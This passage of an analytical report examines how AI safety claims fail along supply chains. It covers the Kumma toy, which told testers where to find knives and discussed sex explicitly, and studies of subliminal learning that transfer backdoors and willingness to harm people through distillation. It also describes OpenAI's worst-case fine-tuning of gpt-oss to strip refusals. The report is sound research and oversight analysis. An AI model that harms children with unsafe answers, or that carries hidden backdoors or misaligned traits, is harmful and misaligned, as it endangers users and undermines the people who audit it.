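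The researchers work for Lexsi Labs, which makes the repair software free for research and audits and offers separate commercial licences. The firm benefits if deployers believe that fine-tuning often damages safety and that software can repair it. The paper is more credible because it reports several failed repairs, but a lender should still test any repair on its own model and prompts.

### When a test pays for itself

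Suppose the assistant has a serious defect with probability q, and a test finds the defect, if one exists, with probability d. The deployer loses L if it releases a defective assistant. Repairing the defect costs r, and the test costs C.

Without a test, the average loss is qL. With one, the deployer always pays C, pays r when the test finds a defect, and loses L when the test misses one. The average cost is then C + qdr + q(1 − d)L. The test is worth running if this is less than qL, which simplifies to:

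q × d × (L − r) > C

The left side is the average loss that could be avoided by knowing in advance, like π_L for a buyer of debt, but it also accounts for an imperfect test and the cost of repair.

For illustration, if q is 0.3, d is 0.8, L is $500,000 and r is $50,000, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 × $450,000, or $108,000. The lender gains from any such test that costs less than $108,000.

The value of d depends on which defect the lender is looking for. For the credit assistant's problem, a fair-lending test might have a d of 0.8, while a general test of harmful requests might have a d of 0.1. The general test would then be worth only $13,500 for this purpose, even if it were excellent at finding other defects. The upstream label does not help much either, because a high general refusal rate is little reason for the lender to lower its estimate of q.

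The formula also assumes that the repair removes the whole loss. If it removed only half, the left side would be 0.3 × 0.8 × ($250,000 − $50,000), or $48,000. A lender with no good repair could abandon the release instead, and r would then be the profit it gave up.

### Losses that fall on applicants

L includes only the lender's losses, but applicants bear much of the harm from unfair lending. The table below keeps the total harm at $500,000 and varies the lender's share. The other figures are unchanged.

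| Lender's share of the harm | Lender's own loss | Value of the test to the lender | Value of testing and repair to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500,000 | $108,000 | $108,000 |
| Half | $250,000 | $48,000 | $108,000 |
| A quarter | $125,000 | $18,000 | $108,000 |
| A tenth | $50,000 | $0 | $108,000 |

Suppose the test costs $20,000. A lender that bears a quarter of the harm would lose $2,000 on average by running it, so skipping the test is rational. But if the lender tested and repaired what it found, the lender and its applicants together would gain $88,000. A lender that bears only a tenth of the harm gains nothing even from a free test, because the repair costs as much as the lender's share of the harm it would prevent. A lender with an even smaller share would do better financially to release an assistant it knew to be defective.

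Lenders may well bear only a small share of the harm. A rejected applicant may never see what the assistant wrote about their religion, and people rarely sue over something they don't know about. The lender can discover the problem with a couple of dozen prompts, but the applicant can't because they have no access to the model.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines how the law affects a firm's reasons to find out about the risks it creates. When courts make firms compensate their victims, the firms' own losses move closer to the total harm. But a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. This limit is called the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists it among the topic's main themes. A start-up lender with $50,000 in assets would be in the bottom row of the table even if a court held it responsible for all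 of the harm.

A regulator could instead require lenders to test. It would also have to require lenders in the bottom row to fix the problems they find, since they gain nothing by doing so. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) uses the long history of lenders' anti-discrimination programmes to show how the design of regulation can shape such testing. By that reasoning, the CFPB's new rule probably weakens lenders' incentive to test for unequal effects, because it reduces the losses they expect from those effects without reducing the harm to applicants.

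## A talking toy built on an unmodified model

If a deployer rents a model and uses it without changing its weights, the upstream developer has tested the same weights that run inside the product. Those tests may still be a poor predictor of how the product behaves. A teddy bear called Kumma became the best-known example in November 2025.

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear sold by FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker. A child holds down a button in its paw and talks, and a speaker inside plays the reply. By default, the replies came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, although buyers could pick another company's model on a website. Nothing in the companies' public statements suggests that FoloToy had fine-tuned GPT-4o.

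### What the testers found

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One toy could not stay connected to the internet. The other two that worked were Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, and Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, which is unrelated to the chatbot of that name. The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence. Some conversations were brief, and others lasted from ten minutes to an hour.

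| Toy | Dangerous objects | Adult topics, brief exchanges | Adult topics, long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Declined most questions, but said where to find plastic bags | Usually changed the subject | Kept to its limits |
| Miko 3 | Declined most questions, but said where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually suggested asking an adult | Remembered a few prompts at most |
| Kumma on GPT-4o | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sex explicitly and raised new sexual topics |

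The testers present these answers as a sample, so the answers show what Kumma could say but not how often it would say it. The testers also accept that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did.

Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match after the testers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from Mistral AI, so the bear gave unsuitable answers with models from two developers. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so its more cautious rocket may have been using an OpenAI model too. This suggests that the toymakers' own software and instructions had a large effect on the answers, though the testers could not establish which models Curio used.

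### Suspension, return and retests

PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day, as Futurism reported, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy withdrew its whole range from sale. The bear was back on the market before the end of the month. According to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025), FoloToy said on its website that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

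When PIRG retested Kumma in December, the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* attributes the improvement to stricter rules that the company's own cloud software enforces and users cannot change. But FoloToy had also changed the model, so the retest cannot show how much each change contributed.

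The improvement has lasted. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys a year later, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two other toys, GoLabs's AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The bunny had also failed the tests the year before, and Alilo had promised a rigorous review.

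### How the same weights produce different answers

A language model's reply depends on its weights and on all the text it receives, which engineers call the context. In a talking toy, software turns the child's speech into text. The product then adds the toymaker's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any stored details about the child. The model writes a reply by calculating which words are likely to follow this text. A filter may check the reply before the speaker plays it.

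Let f(c) be the chance of a harmful reply in context c. The upstream developer's test and the finished product have different mixtures of contexts, so they have different average failure rates:

R_test = Σ P_test(c) × f(c)

R_product = Σ P_product(c) × f(c)

P is the share of conversations with each context. If the weights stay the same, so does f, but the deployer and its customers determine P_product. Suppose a model fails in 0.1 per cent of short conversations and 5 per cent of long ones. If only 1 per cent of the test conversations are long, the developer measures a failure rate of about 0.15 per cent. If 30 per cent of a toy's conversations are long, its failure rate is about 1.6 per cent, about ten times the rate the developer measured.

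Long conversations are risky because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small concession can make a larger one more likely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Miko 3 largely avoided this problem because it didn't keep track of what the user had just said, which also made it less interesting to talk to.

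The system prompt can also weaken refusals. A toymaker wants a cheerful friend that keeps a child talking, and a model told to play that part may continue when it should stop. FoloToy has not published its prompt, so the prompt's role in Kumma's failures is unknown. Neumann and Singh warn that instructions from different companies in the chain can contradict one another and make a model less stable.

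Other products give the model documents and tools. A customer-service assistant might search a company's files and add what it finds to the context, where the model could mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction. Tools make mistakes more serious, because an assistant that can issue refunds may pay out money when one without tools would only have given bad advice.

Filters help the deployer, but how much depends on what the product does after a filter blocks a reply. Suppose a filter blocks 95 per cent of harmful replies, and a user prompts the model to write ten of them in one conversation. If the filter's mistakes are independent, at least one harmful reply gets through in about 40 per cent of such conversations. If the product ends the conversation the first time the filter blocks a reply, the figure falls to 5 per cent, because a harmful reply gets through only when the filter misses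 the first one. Kumma's behaviour in the 2026 tests resembles that of a product that ends the conversation.

The product's users may also differ from the people the model's developer had in mind. OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it lets toy companies build on them and makes those companies responsible for keeping minors safe. A frank answer about sex may be acceptable in a test written for adults. So even if the label on GPT-4o was accurate, FoloToy would have had no evidence about how the model behaved with a five-year-old.

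### Faults between components

Miko 3 had a fairly harmless fault that no test of a single component would explain. When a tester said "Hey Miko, dance", the speech software sometimes detected "CS GO", an abbreviation for a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. The language model then described how players can celebrate in the game, even with the user's age set to five. The model had responded to the text it received, and misrecognizing a name would be a trivial error in most products.

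Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for chains like this one and the one in their mental-health chatbot. They point out that one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. A test of the whole product might reveal that something went wrong, but not which component caused it or which company should fix it.

There are also too many combinations to test. A product with five components, each with three possible settings, has 243 configurations before anyone varies the conversation. AI agents make this worse because they may choose their tools during the task, in combinations nobody foresaw. Neumann and Singh make a conceptual argument and don't measure how common such failures are. A toymaker can at least test the configuration it will sell, using spoken questions and conversations as long as a child would have.

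### When a rented model changes under the same name

A rented model that passes such a test may later behave differently, because the provider can replace the weights without changing the model's name. Kaplan (2026) cites two examples in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. One group compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Another tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

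A deployer could look for such changes by repeating its tests, but a model's answers vary even when the model has not changed. In the 2023 comparison, the same version gave different answers to 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of repeated questions, depending on the model. Kaplan considers a harmful-answer rate that rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. In two tests of 1,000 answers each, that is a rise from four harmful answers to nine. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27 per cent of the time. With 10,000 answers in each test, the counts would be 40 and 90, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that difference.

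Kaplan's method first measures this noise by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. It then compares models that have changed by a known amount. Thirty questions test whether a model seeks more resources or power than its task requires, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six wordings, for 180 prompts per topic, but the analysis counts the six as one question because their answers tend to agree. Another 35 questions are harmful requests from HarmBench. A second AI model judges the answers.

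To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than using a better judge would. A single score for all the questions would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

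When the Qwen model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 per cent of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Measurements of the model's internal activations showed the change throughout, but a deployer that rents a model cannot take these measurements.

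A child won't wait long for an answer, so the toymaker has a reason to shorten the model's reasoning or turn it off. An upstream test with reasoning on could then miss a problem that appears in the toy. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

Companies that rent a model can use this method because it needs only the model's answers, but Kaplan tested it on deliberate fine-tuning, not on a provider's real updates. A toymaker would also have to write its own questions, since a model's willingness to be switched off is a poor guide to what it would tell a child about knives.

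### Pinned versions and notice clauses

A deployer can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, if the provider allows it. The deployer's software then requests a particular dated version of the model instead of a general name, which the provider can redirect to newer weights. The deployer's old tests remain relevant until the provider retires that version, as long as the rest of the product also stays the same.

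Pinning also preserves the model's faults. If the provider releases a version that keeps to its limits better in long conversations, a toy pinned to the old version does not benefit. Pinning the weights may not stop the provider from changing the filters or other software around the model.

A notice clause is a contract term that requires the provider to announce in advance that it will change or retire a model. The notice is useful only if it gives the deployer enough time to respond. If a toymaker needs two weeks to repeat its tests and two more to fix the problems it finds, ten days' notice would force it to either sell an untested toy or withdraw it. A large customer might negotiate a longer period, but a small firm that signs up online usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

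### Relying on the provider to watch

The provider's continuing control is also the best argument for relying on the provider. A bank that sold a mortgage pool in 2006 could not repair the loans in it afterwards. OpenAI can monitor how customers use its models, correct a model for everyone who rents it, and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. It can also notice patterns that no single deployer would see, because it serves thousands of products. If a provider did all this quickly and well, a small deployer might reasonably spend less on its own tests.

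How much monitoring helps depends on how soon the provider acts. If n toys are in use, each has h harmful conversations a day on average, and the provider takes T days to stop them, the total is:

harmful conversations = n × h × T

If 10,000 toys each have one harmful conversation every 1,000 days, ten such conversations happen each day. A provider would allow 900 of them if it took 90 days to act, compared with ten if it took one day. Testing the toy before it goes on sale could prevent all of them. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for inspection when early failures are minor or reversible than when a toy might tell a child where to find knives.

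In Kumma's case, OpenAI acted within a day of PIRG's report, but there is no public sign that its own monitoring had found the problem earlier. Such problems may be hard to detect from text alone, since a conversation about sex breaks no rule if the user is an adult. The provider would have to infer that the user was a child, perhaps from a system prompt that describes a teddy bear.

Providers could ask customers what they are building. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with five companies in 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to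 use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use its Gemini models.

Cutting off a customer also has limits. FoloToy replaced OpenAI's model within weeks, so the suspension ended OpenAI's involvement but did not necessarily protect later buyers of the bear. In 2026 FoloToy was again claiming to offer an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, while OpenAI maintained that the company's access was still revoked. FoloToy's claim may be false, or the company may have opened another account.

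A deployer also can't rely on the provider's monitoring to warn it about faults in its product. The provider monitors use to enforce its own policies, and may suddenly cut off a deployer that breaks them. Testing the bear in hour-long conversations before selling it would probably have cost FoloToy less than withdrawing every toy it made.

### A buffer that the deployer has to build

Under the five conditions for safe reliance, a wrapped model has one advantage over a fine-tuned one, because the upstream label still describes the weights in use. But the wrapped model still fails the condition about handling, because the deployer changes the context and therefore the model's behaviour.

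A filter can contain many of the model's failures by ending the conversation, and the repaired Kumma suggests that even a small company can build one that works. This is the most encouraging part of the case, but deployers can't assume that their own filters work, since Alilo's bunny still failed after it was repaired.

The toys also show why a parent cannot combine different kinds of harm into a single measure of safety. Kumma held explicit conversations but recorded only while somebody held its paw. Curio's rocket was much more careful about what it said, but it recorded everything nearby whenever it was on.

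OpenAI knew about the weakness in long conversations and had published it, while FoloToy knew the model was being sold in a teddy bear. Parents knew less than either company because Kumma gave them no record of what it had told their children, whereas Curio provided full transcripts.

Toymakers wrap models differently, which makes their toys' failures somewhat less correlated, as the contrast between Kumma and the rocket suggests. But several toys have now failed in the same way in long conversations, and when a provider updates or withdraws a model, it affects all the products that depend on that model at the same time. An insurer that covered many toymakers would need to know how many of them use the same model.

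## Five hundred model cards on Hugging Face

A deployer choosing a model to build on would probably start with the model cards, as would an insurer checking which products share a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a study by Sungwon Chae and colleagues, examines the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

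Of these models, 99.6 per cent had a card, 85 per cent stated a licence and 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids.

Obscure models often have no card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67 per cent of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Within the top 500, though, downloads accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the number of safety-related words on a card. The developer's identity was a better predictor, since cards from Meta and Google contained many such words and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has a thorough card.

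### What a keyword count misses

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching each card for words linked to 12 kinds of risk based on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and words about bias in 183.

Some of the words on the list have little to do with safety. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the chemical and nuclear category, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. A card that mentions "strong reasoning capabilities" would count in both, which may be why these two categories are the most common. A warning about offensive language would count as information security. But the list has no word for refusing, so the sentence "The model refused 431 of 440 requests on SORRY-Bench" would not count, although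 a deployer could check it.

A keyword count also can't show whether the developer ran any tests, how the model performed or whether the card is accurate. The weak link with downloads may partly result from this noisy measure and from sampling only popular models.

The researchers also criticize the content of safety sections, which often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures or the kinds of attack that weaken its refusals. A deployer can't do much with that warning, because it is true of almost every language model.

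### A rating without a common scale

A short label can save readers a lot of work if it means the same thing everywhere. The AAA rating misled investors because it stood for much more risk on mortgage securities than on corporate bonds. Model cards have never had a common scale. Chae and colleagues call them "fragmented and noncomparable signals" because each developer decides what to disclose.

An invented example shows how this can hurt a deployer. Two developers each release 100 models, and half of each developer's models are safe enough for the deployer's purpose. The careful developer writes "tested for harmful content" on the cards of 45 safe models and five unsafe ones, while the careless developer writes it on all 100 of its cards.

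| Whose card has the phrase | Models with the phrase | Safe models among them | Share that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Careless developer | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Either, if the deployer can't tell them apart | 150 | 95 | 63% |

A deployer can learn a lot from the phrase if it knows the careful developer's habits, but little otherwise, since half of all the models were safe anyway. The careful developer also gains little from its care, because its cards look the same as its rival's. To learn more from the cards, the deployer would have to find out how each developer tests its models, which is the work a label is supposed to save.

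### A safety card for a single release

Chae and colleagues propose that every open-weight model have a separate safety card with standard headings. The developer would name the models it built on, explain how it trained the model to refuse, and state whether people or AI systems provided the feedback. The developer would also report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, to the same requests disguised as fiction, and to gradual pressure over several turns, along with the size of the test, the judge and the date. Finally, the developer would list known failures and anything it had not tested.

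Each card would cover only one release. The template includes a notice that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivative models", and anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. The notice is consistent with the evidence from medical and lending models. The clinic's supplier would use the original card as a list of things to test again.

Common headings would make omissions easier to spot but would not make the results comparable. Scores on standard benchmarks are optional in the template because its designers consider a model's origins more informative. Two developers could each report that their model refuses 95 per cent of direct requests, even if they used different questions and different judges.

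Developers would also fill in the cards themselves. The researchers accept that some would disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits, as well as checks by the sites that host models. They have not yet tested whether the card reduces misuse.

### Parents that no card names

A developer can build on another company's model by fine-tuning it or by training a separate model on its answers, which is called distillation. Either way, the new model may inherit behaviors that its developer did not choose. Chae and colleagues found that model cards rarely disclose influence through distillation or AI-written training data in any standard form.

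Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but it is optional and unverified, and more than 60 per cent of models on the site document no parent (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). Some of those models may not have one. A card that does discuss a model's origins may give only its earliest ancestor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) sampled 500 cards and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent.

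Information also disappears as a model passes from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives' cards contained wording typical of automatic generation. The licence had changed in 15 per cent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. Derivatives of Gemma-licensed models that changed licence most often moved to Apache or MIT, two standard software licences with no such requirement. A firm that downloads one of these derivatives may never learn of restrictions Google meant it to follow.

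Comparing weights can reveal some undisclosed parent models. The modelDNA tool compares a small sample of a model's weights with those of known base models. In a test on 15 models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 whose parent was among the candidates, and made no false matches.

Such evidence can still be disputed. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and those in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

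These methods can't detect distillation, because the new model's weights come from its own training. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, present this as a strength of their test, which separates descendants from models that only behave alike. The test is less helpful to a deployer who wants to know where a model's behaviour came from.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

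In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire its traits even when the outputs seem to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, use the same basic procedure:

1. An instruction tells a model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls. This model is the teacher.
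2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes any reply that refers to the animal.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They used the open model Qwen2.5-7B and a filter that let through only numbers and separators. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves in its answers, the share rose to 50.4 per cent with the most effective number of added weights.

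An invented model with two weights, u and v, illustrates how training on numbers could pass on a preference. Its output on number tasks is u + v, its preference for owls is v, and both weights start at zero. Raising v to 1 gives the teacher a preference for owls and also changes its number output from 0 to 1. The student, a copy of the original model, is then trained to output 1 on number tasks. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only on numbers.

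Now suppose the student is a different model, whose number output is u − v. The same training leaves u at 0.5 and v at −0.5. The student's output now matches the teacher's numbers perfectly, but its preference for owls has decreased. In this example, the preference transfers only if the student's weights have the same functions as the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues gave a more general argument of this kind. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher under suitable conditions, if both started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with different starting weights, so shared starting weights seemed necessary.

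### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues tested that condition on Pythia, a family of small open models. They varied whether the teacher and student had the same starting weights and the same order of original training data. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how many students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than every control, and the typical size of the effect among those students.

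| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is therefore much stronger when models share a starting point, but it can occur without one. These figures are a poor guide to commercial models because the models compared have only about 160 million weights, and because the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage their general language ability.

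Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues regard it as a side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. In their experiments, it faded when they added too few or too many weights, disappeared when they trained the whole model, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that training the whole model does produce the effect, given the right learning rate and enough data.

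The student model that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers did so in only 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt it had trained with. A deployer that tested a distilled model without that prompt could easily miss an acquired trait.

A fondness for wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on some behaviour) can also transfer. The paper cannot explain why transfer is strong in some settings and weak in others, so a deployer has no reliable rule for deciding which distilled data are safe.

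Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a trait that matters more for safety, using ordinary training data instead of numbers. They made two versions of the model Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to achieve a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen then trained smaller models on only the correct answers.

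The researchers tested these students on scenarios in which an AI manager has to choose between its goal and people's welfare. A student based on the older Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59 per cent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 per cent after learning from the other. For a student based on IBM's Granite, the figures were 52 and 28 per cent. The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and the Granite students showed little difference.

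The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how the students responded to harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A card that reported only refusal rates could be accurate for both students without revealing that one was much more likely to put people at risk. The researchers then gave some students further safety training. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made them more cautious, but those taught by the less cautious teacher still avoided harm less often than those taught by the unaltered Qwen3-32B. Training on example answers alone made all of them much less cautious.

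Experiments like this one and *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) show that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned. The clinic's supplier could run into this problem without thinking of its work as distillation. Suppose it asked a larger model to turn treatment guidelines into practice questions and answers. A doctor could confirm that every answer was correct and still not know what else the assistant would learn from them.

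### Flawed files and their descendants

Security flaws in model files are easier to trace through a family of models than behaviors are. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) follows 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. The flaws it checks for include hidden code that runs as soon as somebody loads the file.

The researchers found 3,757 of these models, or 22.1 per cent, named in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models to make 419 new ones, 43 of which the database had also flagged.

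One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of the 24 had switched to a safer file format, and most had never had a security scan. If other model families are similar, the count of 43 flagged descendants is probably too low.

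These figures measure exposure rather than damage, because a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anybody runs it, and the flagged model with the most mentions is a dummy that programmers use for automated tests. A flaw in a file is also easier to repair than a flaw in behaviour, because converting the file to a safer format can remove hidden code but doesn't change how the model behaves.

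The study still gives reason to doubt that better labels will be enough. The warnings were public and free to look up, but when the researchers analysed recurring patterns in the code that used flagged models, they found no sign that developers had verified where a model came from. Some had turned on a setting that lets a downloaded model run its own code. The theory of debt, in which buyers skip an investigation that costs more than it is worth, can hardly explain why a developer would ignore a free warning about malicious code.

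### Shared ancestors and unequal knowledge

A company that distils a model knows which teacher it used, but a deployer usually has no way to find out. The company could easily fix this by naming the teacher, as the proposed safety card requires.

Naming the teacher model would not show which of its traits the student had acquired. The upstream developer may know no more about this than the deployer does, and a model card includes no safety margin for what neither of them knows.

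When model cards don't disclose ancestry, deployers also can't tell how strongly the models' failures are correlated. Suppose a hospital buys two medical assistants from different suppliers so that each can check the other, and each gives a dangerous answer to 1 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in 10,000. If half of each assistant's errors come from a common ancestor and occur on the same questions, both will be wrong on about one in 200, or 50 times as often. The hospital could learn of this risk from the cards only if both suppliers had named the ancestor.

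Models with a common ancestor don't necessarily fail in the same ways. The medical fine-tunes of Llama went wrong to very different degrees, and a distant teacher may have only a slight effect. But a hospital that doesn't know its models' ancestry can't tell whether its second assistant is a real safeguard.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that make failures easy to isolate and correct. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with the car industry. When cars from several manufacturers develop the same fault, American investigators can trace it to a shared part, and the safety regulator has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966. But the developer of a faulty base model often has no list of the products that contain it, and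 a deployer several steps down the chain may not know that its product is one of them.

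## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a safety claim meant to survive modification

A deployer that can't trace its model's ancestry would gain most from a safety claim that stays true however the model is altered. OpenAI tried to establish such a claim in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download and change. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or withdraw access.

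Before the release, OpenAI therefore estimated how dangerous the larger model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. It reported that the most dangerous version it could make was still less capable overall than o3, a closed model it already offered to customers.

### The worst version OpenAI could make

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by training a near-final copy of the larger model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They kept the modified versions private. The attacker they assumed has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

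Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that was no more capable than o3 would be below it too.

| Biology test | Human standard | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
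| Virology troubleshooting | 40% | Above |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below |

The human standards differ in strictness. The 80 per cent for laboratory knowledge is what experts score when they pool their answers, but the altered model beat the 63 per cent that a strong individual expert scores.

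Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model beat o3 by one point on laboratory knowledge and trailed it on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, o3 also leads on laboratory knowledge, perhaps because the two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, and the altered model did about as well as o3 on average.

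Specialist training made little difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models OpenAI tested could complete any of the five simulated network attacks unaided.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) came close to the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained those models to be dangerous. They would probably have scored higher if it had, so the extra risk from gpt-oss is probably smaller than the comparison suggests.

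### Why a ceiling covers every descendant

Let D be the set of all versions that somebody could make from the released model with a given budget of skill, data and computing. Let c(m) be the dangerous capability of version m, and K the level at which it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's claim has this form:

c(m) ≤ K for every m in D

A refusal rate, by contrast, describes only the tested version, and ordinary fine-tuning can change it a lot. The clinic's supplier creates a new version when it fine-tunes gpt-oss on treatment guidelines, but it spends far less than the attacker OpenAI imagined and isn't trying to make the model dangerous. The resulting assistant is therefore in D, and the ceiling applies to it. The same would be true if the supplier had started from a stranger's fine-tune of gpt-oss without knowing what the stranger did.

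This makes the ceiling the closest AI counterpart to a senior claim. A deployer needs only an upper bound on what its model could help somebody do, much as a pawnbroker needs only a lower bound on what a watch is worth. The ceiling also meets the condition that what backs a claim must not change when the holder handles it. Refusal rates failed that condition when models were fine-tuned or wrapped. The ceiling depends less on symmetric ignorance, too, because OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and gave that attacker OpenAI's best training methods.

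The guarantee doesn't extend beyond D. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to train further. OpenAI left that case out of its threat model. The developers' combined spending can exceed the limit even if each spends less than it. The ceiling also doesn't apply to a different, stronger model trained on gpt-oss's answers, because that model has its own capabilities.

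### A buffer of unknown size

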